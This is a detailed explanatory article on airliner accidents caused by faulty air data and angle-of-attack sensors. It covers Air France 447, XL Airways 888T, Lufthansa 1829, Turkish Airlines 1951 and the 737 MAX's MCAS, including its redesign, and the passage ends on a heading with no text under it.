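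When the flight director bars returned automatically, they could be in a different mode. Before the fault, they were guiding the pilots to hold the cruising altitude. About 21 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, they reappeared in a mode that holds a vertical speed, with a target climb of 6,000 feet per minute, about the rate at which the aircraft was already climbing. They disappeared and returned twice more, now with a target of 1,400 feet per minute, and then stayed visible for 53 seconds.

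The stall warning started four seconds into that period. The pilot needed to lower the nose, but the bars showed the pitch required to keep climbing, which increases as an aircraft loses speed. The BEA calculates that following the bars could have led the pilot to a nose-up pitch of about 12.5 degrees.

The BEA thinks the pilot flying probably tried to follow the flight director bars, though no recording shows where the pilot was looking, and the strong initial pull on the stick came before the bars first returned. The bars may also have been more believable because they had disappeared and come back, since a pilot could reasonably take their return as a sign that the data were good again. Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed tells crews to switch the flight director off, but the bars reappeared in all 13 earlier events, which suggests that none of those crews had done so. The BEA questions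 whether the bars should return automatically.

### Why the stall warning fell silent

In alternate law, a synthetic voice calls "stall" when the highest valid angle of attack passes a threshold. Above about Mach 0.3, the threshold falls as Mach number rises, because a wing stalls at a smaller angle when flying fast. A falsely low Mach number therefore raises the threshold and makes the warning less sensitive.

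Falsely low Mach readings probably cut the stall warning short in the first few seconds. According to the BEA's reconstruction, all three readings became so low that the warning threshold jumped to about 10 degrees, well above the real angle of attack. The warning sounded for 0.9 seconds and then for 0.4, when it should have lasted about two seconds longer and then come on again. Such short bursts are easier for a crew to dismiss than a steady warning.

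The stall warning later stopped for a different reason. It had started again 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped as the aircraft fell at about 10,000 feet per minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The BEA confirms that when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the system treats all three angles of attack as invalid, and the warning cannot sound without a valid angle.

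The rule is sensible because a vane without enough airflow to align it can point anywhere and set off false warnings, for example on the ground. In a deep stall, however, the measured airspeed can be low even when there is plenty of airflow. At the end of the flight, the aircraft was moving forwards at 107 knots over the ground and falling at almost the same speed, which gives about 150 knots through the air, ignoring wind. But the air was coming from far below the nose, and pitot probes read too low when the flow is so far off their axis. The vanes had enough airflow to align, and the angles that the system discarded were evidence of the stall.

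Lowering the nose therefore restarted the stall warning, because it reduced the angle of attack and raised the measured speeds, which made the angle readings valid again. Raising the nose stopped it. The warning restarted ten times, and at least twice the pilot flying responded by pulling the nose up.

The 60-knot rule did not cause the stall, and the BEA thinks it was doubtless too late to recover by this stage. The rule may have mainly affected the captain, who returned to the cockpit a few seconds before the continuous warning stopped. After that, silence could mean either that the angle of attack was safe or that the system was rejecting the angle-of-attack readings as invalid.

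### The earlier events and the choice of probe

Counts of earlier events differ because they cover different periods and sources. The BEA counted 13 events for which five airlines could supply enough data. Ten operators reported to Airbus 16 incidents between February 2005 and March 2009 in which water or ice might have blocked at least two probes. In December 2008, Airbus presented 17 cases from 2003 to 2008 to the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Nine were from 2008, and Airbus could not explain the sudden increase. These lists overlap, so adding them would count some events twice.

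The autopilot disconnected in all 13 of the BEA's cases, and the stall warning sounded in nine. All the aircraft stayed within their flight limits, and apart from a few deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. Airbus had classed a sudden loss of airspeed as "major", two grades below catastrophic, because it assumed that airlines trained crews in the procedure for it. But the BEA found no sign that any of the 13 crews applied it. The flights ended safely for other reasons, such as pilots making small control inputs and the ice melting quickly, so they were weak evidence that the procedure would protect future crews.

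One event that the BEA left out of the 13 because it had no crew report resembled Air France 447 much more closely. On 12 November 2003, at least two probes iced up on an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled back, one of them as far as the stick would go, and the angle of attack reached 10 degrees. They responded to the stall warnings by pushing the nose down hard, and the altitude changed by less than 600 feet.

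In 2001, the French regulator ordered airlines to replace the A330's original Goodrich pitot probes by the end of 2003, and one of the approved replacements was the Thales C16195AA. In September 2007, Airbus recommended a newer Thales model, the C16195BA, and said that it performed better in severe icing, but dropped that claim in a November 2008 revision. By then Air Caraïbes had reported two events and decided to change the probes on all its A330s. EASA received the airline's letter in September 2008, reviewed the matter with Airbus, and concluded in March 2009 that the situation did not justify making the change mandatory.

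Thales had compared the two probe models in February 2009, under harsher icing than the specifications required, and found the newer one better. Air France modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the accident. Nobody can say whether the newer probes would have stayed clear on that flight, because the tests could not reproduce all the conditions in a real cloud.

### Causes and court rulings

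The BEA listed other causes besides the iced probes and the control inputs that led to the stall. Neither copilot connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. The copilot who was not flying noticed the climb late, and the correction that followed was too small.

The BEA attributes much of this to conditions that the two copilots had not created. The copilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there. The cockpit did not clearly indicate the airspeed disagreement that the computers had detected, and the flight director may have made the wrong inputs look right. The system for learning from earlier events had also failed to reveal that crews were not using the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

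The BEA's investigations do not assign blame, and French courts have disagreed about who is to blame. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but it later went to trial. In 2023 a court acquitted Airbus and Air France, finding that both had made mistakes but that nobody could prove they caused the crash.

On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. According to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026), it held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each 225,000 euros, the maximum. The court found that Airbus had underestimated the seriousness of the sensor problems and had not properly informed the airlines' crews. It faulted Air France over its training and what it told its crews. The presiding judge said the lower court had ignored the chain of causes within which the pilots acted.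 The court of appeal did not rule out pilot errors but held that the crew had too little preparation for such a complex failure.

Airbus (2026) announced the same day that it would appeal to the Court of Cassation, which reviews questions of law. It pointed out that the conviction contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' own submissions.

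## XL Airways 888T and Lufthansa 1829: two frozen vanes outvote a good one

On both XL Airways 888T in 2008 and Lufthansa 1829 in 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack vanes froze at about 4 degrees, and the computers used their readings instead of those from the vane that still worked. Both aircraft belonged to the Airbus A320 family and had automatic stall protection. XL Airways 888T was about to stall, but the protection never activated because the 4-degree reading was far below the true angle. Lufthansa 1829 was climbing normally, but at its speed a reading of 4 degrees was high enough to activate the protection, and the computers pushed the nose down even though the aircraft was not stalling.

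### Water inside the sensors

The A320 that flew as XL Airways 888T belonged to Air New Zealand, and its lease was ending. It had spent most of November 2008 at Perpignan in southern France for maintenance and repainting. Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the fuselage. The maintenance manual calls for tape over the gaps around the base of each vane before a rinse, but the workers left the sensors unprotected (Albright 2016, which reprints many of the BEA's findings). Water got into two of the sensors and remained inside.

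Electric current heats the vanes in flight, but the Flight Safety Foundation explains that it does not heat the inside of the sensor body. At about 32,000 feet, water from a single rinse froze on the internal bearings of sensors 1 and 2. This common-cause failure locked their vanes at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees, which are normal angles for cruise.

### A test of protection that could not work

The lease required a series of in-flight checks, including one of the stall protection. In this check, the pilots slow the aircraft by about one knot per second, which raises the angle of attack. The computers should first stop the automatic trim, then apply full thrust, and finally keep the angle below the stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Airbus's manual for its own test crews puts this check at 14,000 feet and requires a briefing on the minimum speeds, so the pilots know when to abandon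 the check if the protection does not activate.

Neither XL Airways pilot had trained for such flights. According to the BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, the crew had to shorten the flight because they could not carry out the programme in general airspace. They did the low-speed check during the approach, starting at about 4,000 feet and levelling off at 3,000. The captain asked for the speed values, but the Air New Zealand pilot in the cockpit did not give any.

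The displays gave no usable limit either. An A320 marks the speeds at which its protections should act, and it needs the angle of attack to work them out. In steady level flight, lift is constant, so the calculation is roughly

V(limit) = V × √[(α − α₀) / (α(limit) − α₀)]

where V is the current speed, α the measured angle, α₀ the angle that gives no lift and α(limit) the angle at which the protection acts. With a working vane, α rises as V falls, and the limit stays where it is. With a frozen vane, the square root never changes. If α is stuck at 4 degrees, α₀ is −2 and α(limit) is 12, the marked limit is always 65 per cent of the current speed: 131 knots when the aircraft flies at 200, and 79 knots when it flies at 120. The BEA found this pattern in the recorded data. The crew were slowing towards a mark that moved away from them as fast as they approached it.

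### Sixty-two seconds

The stall warning sounded at 2,910 feet and 99 knots, although the protections should have stopped the aircraft from flying slower than about 107 knots. The warning came from vane 3, which the protections had excluded but which could still set off the alarm.

The captain applied full thrust and pushed the stick forward, as pilots were then taught to do. By that time the automatic trim had moved the stabilizer from 4.4 degrees to its nose-up limit of 11.2 degrees in 35 seconds. Working protections would have stopped the trim earlier, so the frozen vanes both disabled the stall protection and made the stall harder to recover from.

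Ten seconds after the warning began, the rolling and pitching had made the airspeed readings diverge so much that the computers treated all three air data units as failed. The computers then switched from normal law to direct law, which has no automatic trim. The pilots got a message to trim by hand, but nobody turned the trim wheel.

The recovery seemed to be working for a few seconds, as the warning stopped, the wings came almost level and the speed rose to 138 knots. But the extra speed also strengthened the stabilizer's effect, and the engines, which hang below the wings, were pushing the nose up at full thrust. Even with the stick fully forward, the captain could not hold the nose down. It rose to 57 degrees, the speed fell below 40 knots, and the aircraft stalled again. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first warning.

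The BEA attributed the accident to the improvised check as well as the blocked vanes. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives also lists the BEA's findings of poor coordination between the three pilots and possible fatigue. The check was meant to test whether the protection worked, and it showed that it did not. If the crew had done the check at 14,000 feet with agreed minimum speeds, they might have stopped at 107 knots and reported a fault.

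### A false stall in a normal climb

Lufthansa 1829, an A321 with 109 people on board, left Bilbao for Munich in rain. According to the BFU, vanes 1 and 2 froze about eight minutes after take-off, at 19,500 feet and −35 °C, and the angle of attack calculated from them stayed near 4.5 degrees for the next hour and a half. The manufacturer later examined all three sensors with the BFU present and found no dirt, damage or defect that would explain the blockage.

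The protection's angle-of-attack threshold, like the stall warning's, falls as Mach number rises. The captain noticed the protection speed band rising unusually fast on the speed scale. The copilot reduced the rate of climb to let the aircraft gain speed, which would normally have lowered the angle of attack and increased the margin below the threshold. But with the vanes frozen, the measured angle could not fall, and the rising Mach number lowered the threshold towards it.

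Then the copilot disconnected the autopilot. With the autopilot on, the protection takes over only if the angle exceeds the threshold by a full degree, but in manual flight it takes over at the threshold. At Mach 0.675 the threshold was 4.2 degrees and the calculated angle was 0.3 degrees higher, so the protection became active at once.

When this protection is active, the stick selects an angle of attack. Pulling it fully back selected the maximum allowed, 5.8 degrees at that moment. Releasing it selected the 4.2-degree threshold, and the computers moved the elevators to bring the measured angle down to that value. But the vanes were frozen, so lowering the nose could not change the reading. Over 15 seconds the copilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, yet the pitch went from 4.5 degrees nose-up to 3.5 nose-down and the descent reached about 4,000 feet per minute. The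 captain took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet, after losing about 4,000 feet.

From then on, the captain had to hold the stick about two-thirds back to stay level at Mach 0.79. If the selected angle rises in proportion to stick movement, and the gap between threshold and maximum was still 1.6 degrees, the maximum had fallen to about 5 degrees. By that estimate, if the vanes had frozen half a degree higher, the captain would have needed full back stick to hold altitude. Airbus later warned operators that in some cases even full back stick might not stop the nose from going down.

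### Why switching off a unit restored control

About a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the flight control computers rejected the only working vane. They compared each reading with the average of all three. Suppose two vanes are stuck at 4.5 degrees and the third correctly reads 1.5. The average is 3.5, so the stuck vanes are 1 degree away from it and the working one is 2 degrees away. A lone correct reading is always twice as far from the average as two matching false ones. Vane 3, the working one, had little influence even before it was rejected, because the A321's computers used only units 1 and 2 for their calculations as long as both passed this comparison.

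The crew found no procedure that fitted their situation. They confirmed the airspeed by checking it against pitch and engine power. Resetting two of the flight computers changed nothing. The airline's technicians on the ground had received the angle-of-attack values from all three units in an automatic message. They first suggested switching off air data unit 3, which had no effect because the flight control computers were already ignoring it. Then they realised that vanes 1 and 2 might have frozen, and suggested that switching off unit 2 might be enough. The crew did so 55 minutes after the protection activated, and no longer had to pull on the stick.

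This worked even though vane 1 was still frozen. With unit 3 rejected and unit 2 off, the flight control computers had only one source left and changed to alternate law, which turned the protection off. The crew could then use the autopilot and automatic trim again. The computers had stopped using the false readings to push the nose down, but had never identified them as false.

### How a computer could recognise a frozen vane

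The simplest test is to check whether a vane's reading changes. Gusts and small control movements keep a healthy vane moving, so a reading that stays constant for minutes is suspicious. On Lufthansa 1829, two vanes had been stuck for at least about seven minutes when the protection activated. On XL Airways 888T, two had been stuck for about 40 minutes when the aircraft stalled. An alarm triggered by two minutes of constant readings would have caught the fault on both flights.

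But a healthy vane may also barely move in smooth air, especially if the computer rounds off small changes. Requiring another vane to be moving at the same time is one way to avoid false alarms. AeroInside's *Transavia France B738 at Paris on Feb 8th 2018* relays an analysis of a Boeing 737 whose right vane had been sticking since March 2015. The right vane's readings changed in long steps while the left vane's changed much more freely, so comparing them could have exposed the fault almost three years earlier. The comparison would not help if every vane froze.

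In *Measuring the Angle of Attack*, Raab and Fezans (2024) tried more elaborate checks on recordings from an A320 research aircraft. All its sensors were working, so the results help estimate how often each check raises false alarms, but not how well it would detect a real fault.

One of their checks uses the aircraft's rotation and acceleration to calculate how fast the angle of attack should be changing, and compares that with the rate measured by the vane. With healthy sensors, the two rates differed by up to 0.3 degrees per second as the aircraft slowed almost to a stall, and by nearly 1 degree per second during abrupt elevator movements. The angle rose by only about 0.13 degrees per second during the slowdown, so a frozen vane would have caused a smaller discrepancy than the check's ordinary errors. XL Airways 888T slowed about three times as fast, which would have made the discrepancy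 roughly as large as those errors, but still too small for a prompt and reliable alarm. Averaging over half a minute would help if the errors cancel out.

The lift equation suits a slow aircraft better. Raab and Fezans fitted their version to more than 360 test manoeuvres, and it agreed closely with the vane in a steady turn. But near the stall its estimate was almost 2 degrees too low, because lift no longer rises in proportion to the angle. A threshold below 2 degrees could therefore reject healthy vanes just when the aircraft needs stall protection. A threshold of 3 degrees would have been tight enough for XL Airways 888T, since the frozen readings were probably wrong by 10 degrees or more when the stall warning sounded.

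On Lufthansa 1829 the same check might have come too late. A reading only 0.3 degrees above the threshold was enough to activate the protection, and the working vane was still close enough to the others for the computers to accept it. After the descent, the wing needed a smaller angle to carry the same weight because the speed was higher and the air denser. If the frozen value was about right when the protection activated, and α₀ was −2 degrees, the true angle after the descent would have been about 2 degrees, or 2.5 below the frozen reading. The lift equation could have exposed the fault then, long before the technicians did, but too late to prevent the descent, whereas a test for missing variation could have prevented it.

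Another check calculates the angle of attack from the aircraft's motion over the ground, without accounting for wind. In a turn with 20 degrees of bank and a steady 42-knot wind, its result differed from a working vane's reading by nearly 2 degrees. Raab and Fezans recommend combining methods, using the lift equation in steady flight and the rate check during manoeuvres.

The A320 already had a crude version of the lift check. One computer estimates the aircraft's weight from its angle of attack, and another subtracts the fuel burned from the take-off weight. According to the airline PIA's *Flight Crew Operating Manual* (2018), a message appears when the two figures differ by more than 7 tonnes. If a vane is frozen and the flaps stay where they are, the lift-based estimate falls with the square of the speed, so a 6 per cent loss of speed would trigger the message on a 60-tonne aircraft. The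 message appeared on XL Airways 888T, but the crew missed it. It read "CHECK GW", for gross weight, on a screen that pilots use mainly for flight planning, and it did not indicate that a vane was frozen.

### Remedies before and after Lufthansa 1829

EASA knew of the hazard two years before the Lufthansa flight. Its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2012-0264-E* (2012) describes an A330 on which all the vanes blocked during a climb and the protection activated as the Mach number increased. EASA suspected the conical plates that held the vanes, which it had required on A320-family aircraft. It introduced an emergency procedure for aircraft with those plates and later ordered airlines to replace them with flat ones. After replacing the plates, an airline had to remove the procedure from the aircraft's manual.

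That may be why the Lufthansa crew found no procedure that fitted. Two vanes stuck at the same angle are dangerous whatever the cause, but EASA tied the procedure to one suspected part, which left crews without it when vanes froze for another reason.

On 8 December 2014, a month after Lufthansa 1829, Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three air data units if the protection activated wrongly. This forces the aircraft into alternate law whichever vanes have frozen, so the crew do not have to identify them. EASA (2014) issued an emergency directive the next day that made the procedure mandatory from 11 December. However, a crew who mistook a genuine activation for a false one would switch off the stall protection when they needed it.

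EASA later required airlines to replace certain UTC Aerospace sensors, the make on the Lufthansa aircraft, and some older Sextant ones. According to *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0135R3* (2018), these appeared more vulnerable to bad weather than a Thales model intended for heavy rain. Airlines had between 4 and 22 months to replace them, depending on the aircraft and sensor, and could keep one type of UTC sensor in the standby position. Using different makes together makes it less likely that a weakness in one design will disable all three vanes, but two Thales vanes could still freeze together and outvote the third. EASA (2015) ordered similar replacements on the A330 and A340.

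The US Department of Transportation describes new monitoring software that better detects blocked vanes, including several blocked at once. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2019) then required a later version on about 1,250 American aircraft, at a cost of up to $8,225 each. A pilots' union asked the FAA to cut the A320's deadline from 36 months to 24, to match the other models, but the FAA kept EASA's timetable. The directives do not describe the new test or give its false-alarm rate, so it is unclear whether Airbus chose a check for missing variation, a lift equation or something else. EASA trusts the changes enough that it does not allow the emergency procedure to remain in the manuals of modified aircraft (EASA, 2019).

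The German investigation appears never to have produced a final report. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, last revised in August 2025, cites none. The BFU held off making recommendations because Airbus and EASA had already acted. It planned to use airlines' flight data to estimate how likely a repeat was.

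## Automation that read a single sensor: Turkish Airlines 1951 and the 737 MAX

On the Airbus flights, the computers compared three sensors and sometimes used the wrong ones, but two functions on the Boeing 737 each used one sensor without checking it against another. The autothrottle on Turkish Airlines 1951 took its height from one radio altimeter, and MCAS on the 737 MAX took its angle of attack from one vane. Each aircraft carried a second, working sensor, but Boeing relied on the pilots to notice and correct an error.

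### Turkish Airlines 1951: a landing mode at 2,000 feet

The 737-800's autothrottle used the left radio altimeter by default and switched to the right one only if the left system flagged its own reading as faulty. The right altimeter therefore gave no protection against a wrong height that the left system accepted as valid. On the approach to Amsterdam, the captain's display showed −8 feet while the first officer's showed the correct height.

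According to the Dutch Safety Board, the autothrottle entered its landing mode when four conditions were true:

- The radio height was below 27 feet.
- The flaps were extended by more than 12.5 degrees.
- The autothrottle was in a mode that controls speed.
- The aircraft was not holding a selected altitude, or climbing or descending to one.

The last three conditions are normal on any approach, so only the radio height condition kept the autothrottle from cutting the power early. The fourth was not met while the autopilot held 2,000 feet, but when the crew selected a descent of 1,400 feet per minute, the throttles moved to idle.

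At first, the pilots would have expected low power. The aircraft had joined the final approach only 5.5 nautical miles from the runway, above the glide path (the ideal line of descent), so it had to descend and slow down at the same time. Their displays showed "RETARD", but Dekker notes that no autothrottle indication in the cockpit was unique to the landing mode.

When the stall warning came, the first officer pushed the throttles forward. The captain then took control, apparently interrupting that movement, and the autothrottle, which was still engaged, pulled the throttles back. The crew did not select full thrust until nine seconds after the warning began. By then the aircraft had stalled and was about 350 feet above the ground. The Dutch Safety Board says an immediate, correct recovery would have kept it flying.

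In 2004, Boeing's safety review board had discussed two flights on which the same fault, a negative radio height, triggered the landing mode, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After a statistical analysis and simulator tests, the board decided that this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warning to step in. Boeing told airlines not to use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for an approach if a radio altimeter was out of order before departure, but it issued no such instruction for a failure in flight.

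Boeing later defended that omission, arguing that a checklist needs a fault the crew can readily identify and that the second altimeter would take over from the first. But the second altimeter could not take over when the error went undetected. The Dutch Safety Board accepted that a checklist might be the wrong place for the information, but thought Boeing should have given it to pilots in 2004.

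### How the original MCAS worked

The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) traces MCAS to the size and placement of the MAX's new engines. Boeing's tests and analysis suggested that the engines and their housings would make the control column easier to pull at high angles of attack, as the aircraft neared a stall. Certification rules do not allow this. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on Lion Air 610, from Indonesia's KNKT, adds that Boeing also had a commercial reason. It wanted the MAX to handle so much like the previous 737 that pilots could switch without simulator training.

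MCAS could activate only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that varied with Mach number. Only one of the two flight control computers, the master, ran MCAS on a given flight. The left computer was master after power-up, and the role then alternated from flight to flight. Each computer received its angle of attack from the vane on its own side, so a faulty vane could trigger MCAS on one flight and not affect it on the next.

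In the first design, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low Mach numbers and 0.65 at high ones. The stabilizer's whole range is 17.1 degrees. During one activation on Lion Air 610, the stabilizer moved 2 degrees in 8 seconds. At that rate, a full 2.5-degree movement takes about 10 seconds.

The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel. Five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS reset, and if the measured angle was still high, it moved the stabilizer again. The FAA (2020) found that a press of any length could lead to another command, and that each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount from its current position. Boeing had assumed that pilots would trim until the aircraft was fully back in balance. If they trimmed almost not at all between commands,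 two full low-speed commands would move the stabilizer from 5 degrees on the cockpit scale to zero, the nose-down limit.

On earlier 737s, pulling the column back stops the stabilizer from moving nose-down. MCAS was designed to act while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this safeguard whenever MCAS was active.

### Lion Air 610: the replacement vane

Each of the 737's vanes turns two resolvers, which measure the vane's angle independently. One sends its reading to the ADIRU and the other to the computer that operates the stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall.

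The left sensor originally fitted to the Lion Air aircraft had an intermittent break in the wiring of one resolver. The aircraft's computers detected the fault and replaced the speed and altitude on the captain's display with warning flags. On 28 October 2018, engineers at Denpasar in Bali installed a repaired sensor, which read about 21 degrees too high. Its circuits worked, so the computers could not detect the error and accepted the readings.

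KNKT traced the replacement sensor to Xtra Aerospace, a Florida company that had repaired it a year earlier. During calibration, a technician fixes the vane at its zero position and turns each resolver until a meter reads 45 degrees. The company's meter had a second mode that subtracts an offset from the reading. Investigators calibrated a similar sensor with the meter in that mode and the offset set to 25 degrees. Both resolvers ended up off by the same 25 degrees, so comparing them would not have revealed the error, and the sensor passed the tests for return to service. The original error could have happened this way, but nobody could check the actual sensor because searchers found no identifiable pieces of it.

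A test after installation should still have caught the error. When Boeing and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) fitted a sensor with a deliberate 33-degree error, it failed the same kind of test. The engineer in Denpasar reported a satisfactory result but had not recorded the values, and the photographs supplied as evidence did not show the accident aircraft. KNKT could not establish that the test had succeeded.

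The stick shaker ran throughout the next flight, to Jakarta, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor, and the crew trimmed by hand and landed safely. But the captain's maintenance report mentioned only disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light, so the engineers flushed the pressure lines, cleaned a connector, and left the vane on the aircraft.

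On Lion Air 610 the next morning, MCAS activated soon after the crew raised the flaps. The captain kept countering it with the trim switches and mostly held the stabilizer above 5 degrees on the scale. The captain then handed control to the first officer, apparently without explaining how much trimming the aircraft needed. MCAS moved the stabilizer from 5.4 to 3.4 degrees, and the first officer trimmed back for only one second. A later four-second correction recovered half a degree, which MCAS could undo in two seconds. The pull on the column reached 103 pounds, above the certification limit of 75 pounds for brief two-handed use. The recording ended 54 seconds after the movement from 5.4 to 3.4 degrees, with the stabilizer almost fully nose-down.

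### Ethiopian 302: a larger error and a disputed cause

According to the Ethiopian investigators, the reading from the left angle-of-attack vane on Ethiopian 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, while the right vane's never exceeded 15.3. The gap of about 59 degrees was nearly three times that on Lion Air 610. No airliner climbs at such an angle of attack, so even a simple plausibility check could have rejected the left vane's reading.

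The Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault, which they linked to defects in the aircraft's manufacture. The NTSB and the French BEA thought it more likely that something, probably a bird, had struck the vane. A sudden jump in the sensor's reading just after take-off fits a strike well but does not rule out an electrical failure.

The cause of the bad signal matters for judging how well Boeing built the aircraft, but much less for judging MCAS. Birds hit aircraft often enough that designers have to expect one to destroy a vane, and one bad signal from any cause was enough to make MCAS push the nose down.

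### How a single-sensor design passed

Boeing rated a false MCAS activation as "major". If Boeing had rated it "catastrophic", the rule against catastrophic single failures would have barred MCAS from relying on one angle-of-attack vane.

The hazard rating for a false MCAS activation came from simulator tests in late 2012, when MCAS could move the stabilizer by only 0.6 degrees. Boeing reassessed the rating in 2016, after raising the limit more than fourfold at low speed. Its test pilots rated a false activation at low Mach numbers as "minor". A false activation at high Mach numbers was more serious, but the limit there had risen by just 0.05 degrees, so the overall rating stayed the same.

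That reasoning is sound for a single activation in isolation. But according to KNKT, the tests reproduced only the stabilizer's movement, not the vane fault that might cause it, so the test pilots did not have to deal with a stick shaker and disagreeing speed and altitude readings at the same time. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* also relays the criticism that Boeing had not examined repeated false activations.

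Boeing argued that trained pilots could recover. It expected them to notice the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier column, and then level the aircraft with the column alone or with trim. If the stabilizer kept moving, they would follow the existing runaway-stabilizer procedure and use the cutout switches. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models and considered them consistent with FAA guidance. The crew of the flight to Jakarta had recovered this way, although they had another pilot in the cockpit to help. In KNKT's simulator sessions, the aircraft stayed controllable as long as the pilots kept countering MCAS with trim.

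KNKT objected that the assumptions about pilots, combined with repeated activations, had proved "incorrect and inconsistent with the FHA classification of Major" (the functional hazard assessment, or FHA, sets the severity rating). The FAA found that several MCAS commands could move the stabilizer so far out of position that pilots could not compensate with the column alone, which undermines one of Boeing's central assumptions.

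Nine days after the Lion Air accident, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised runaway stabilizer procedure. Ethiopian 302 crashed four months later. Its crew used the cutout switches but had trouble trimming by hand, and the electric trim later came back on. The FAA then required a design whose safety after a stabilizer failure did not depend on how quickly pilots carried out a procedure. The evidence supports that stricter requirement because recovery was possible but too uncertain to justify leaving out a comparison between the vanes.

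### Why MCAS did not compare the vanes

The 737 MAX was supposed to show "AOA DISAGREE" on both pilots' displays if the readings from its angle-of-attack vanes differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds in flight. But the display software activated this message only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which about 20 per cent of airlines had chosen and Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled a correction for 2020.

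Even that slow, coarse comparison could have prevented the false activations on Lion Air 610 if Boeing had connected it to MCAS. The angle-of-attack vanes already disagreed during the take-off run, and the aircraft had been airborne for more than a minute before MCAS first moved the stabilizer.

MCAS could have been designed to switch off when the two vanes disagreed, as the corrected version does, without identifying which one was wrong. The pilots would have lost some help with the feel of the controls near a stall, which is a much smaller hazard than an aircraft that repeatedly pushes its nose down.

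The 737's layout partly explains the lack of a comparison, which would have needed data from the vane on the other side. This was feasible because the display computers already exchanged data to compare speeds and altitudes. The severity rating probably mattered more, because once Boeing had classed a false activation as something a crew could handle, its safety analysis gave it little reason to add a comparison.

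KNKT concluded that the crew of the earlier flight to Jakarta would most likely have reported the "AOA DISAGREE" message if it had appeared. The maintenance procedure for that message required engineers to check the angle-of-attack values, so they could have found the miscalibrated vane before Lion Air 610 took off. Boeing had described the message as supplementary information that pilots did not need for safe flight.

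## The 737 MAX redesign and its angle-of-attack cross-checks

On 18 November 2020, 20 months after grounding the 737 MAX, the FAA allowed it to return to service with new flight control software. Boeing kept the two angle-of-attack vanes and MCAS, which the MAX still needed to meet the rules on control feel. The new MCAS uses both vanes, and separate limits restrict what it can do if both are wrong.

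### Comparing and combining the two vanes

Each flight control computer now receives readings from both vanes and compares them in flight once the flaps are up. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for longer than a set time, the computer switches off MCAS for the rest of the flight, along with speed trim, an older 737 function that moves the stabilizer when the speed changes in manual flight. A "SPEED TRIM FAIL" light comes on, and the airline must repair the fault before the next flight. According to the FAA, Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for sensor tolerances and for brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose.

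The "AOA DISAGREE" message now works on every MAX, but it still appears only when the two vanes' readings differ by more than 10 degrees for 10 seconds. A vane that is 7 degrees off would disable MCAS without triggering the message.

An error below 5.5 degrees passes the comparison, so the software has a second step that takes the middle of three numbers: the left reading, the right reading and its own previous result, which starts at zero. Suppose the previous result was 4 degrees, the right vane is steady at 4, and a faulty left vane swings between 2 and 8. The middle of 8, 4 and 4 is 4, and so is the middle of 2, 4 and 4, so the swings never reach MCAS. A single spike to 50.6 degrees would not change the result either.

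The angle MCAS uses changes only when both vanes read above it or both read below it, and then only as far as the nearer reading. MCAS therefore follows the lower vane while the angle is rising and the higher one while it is falling. A vane that reads 5 degrees too high cannot trigger MCAS early, though it can delay the reset. A vane that reads 5 degrees too low delays MCAS until the true angle is 5 degrees past the threshold.

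Members of the public raised concerns about the offset and about whether the calculation might diverge or oscillate. The FAA responded in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the order that made the new software mandatory, that it had tested MCAS with oscillating inputs and with offsets of up to 5.5 degrees and found it safe. The calculation also cannot diverge in theory, because its result always lies between the two current readings.

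The system does not compare the two angle-of-attack vanes when the ADIRU detects a broken circuit and marks one vane's data invalid. MCAS then uses only the other vane. The redesigned system would have done the same during the intermittent wiring break in the Lion Air aircraft's original sensor. The FAA accepted this because it considers a second, undetected failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because such a failure would cause only one MCAS command.

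### One command, with a ceiling

The original MCAS could start again each time a pilot released the trim switches. The redesigned version gives one command for each high angle-of-attack event, and the angle has to fall well below the threshold before MCAS can act again. That command can still move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. If a pilot trims partway through, MCAS pauses and can then use only the rest of the command, which is at most 1 degree if it has already used 1.5 of 2.5 degrees. When the angle of attack comes down, MCAS removes the nose-down trim it added after the pilot's last input.

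MCAS also activates only if the measured angle of attack rises from below the threshold to above it after the flaps are up and while a pilot is flying by hand. A vane that already reads above the threshold when the flaps come up does not meet this condition.

MCAS commands from several genuine events in quick succession could still add up, so the computer also compares the stabilizer's position with its position at the first activation. If the difference reaches a set limit, MCAS and speed trim switch off for the rest of the flight. Boeing set the limit so that pilots can hold the aircraft level with the column alone. The reference position resets after one minute on autopilot or five minutes of manual flight below the threshold. The FAA does not expect the limit ever to be reached.

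### Two computers checking each other

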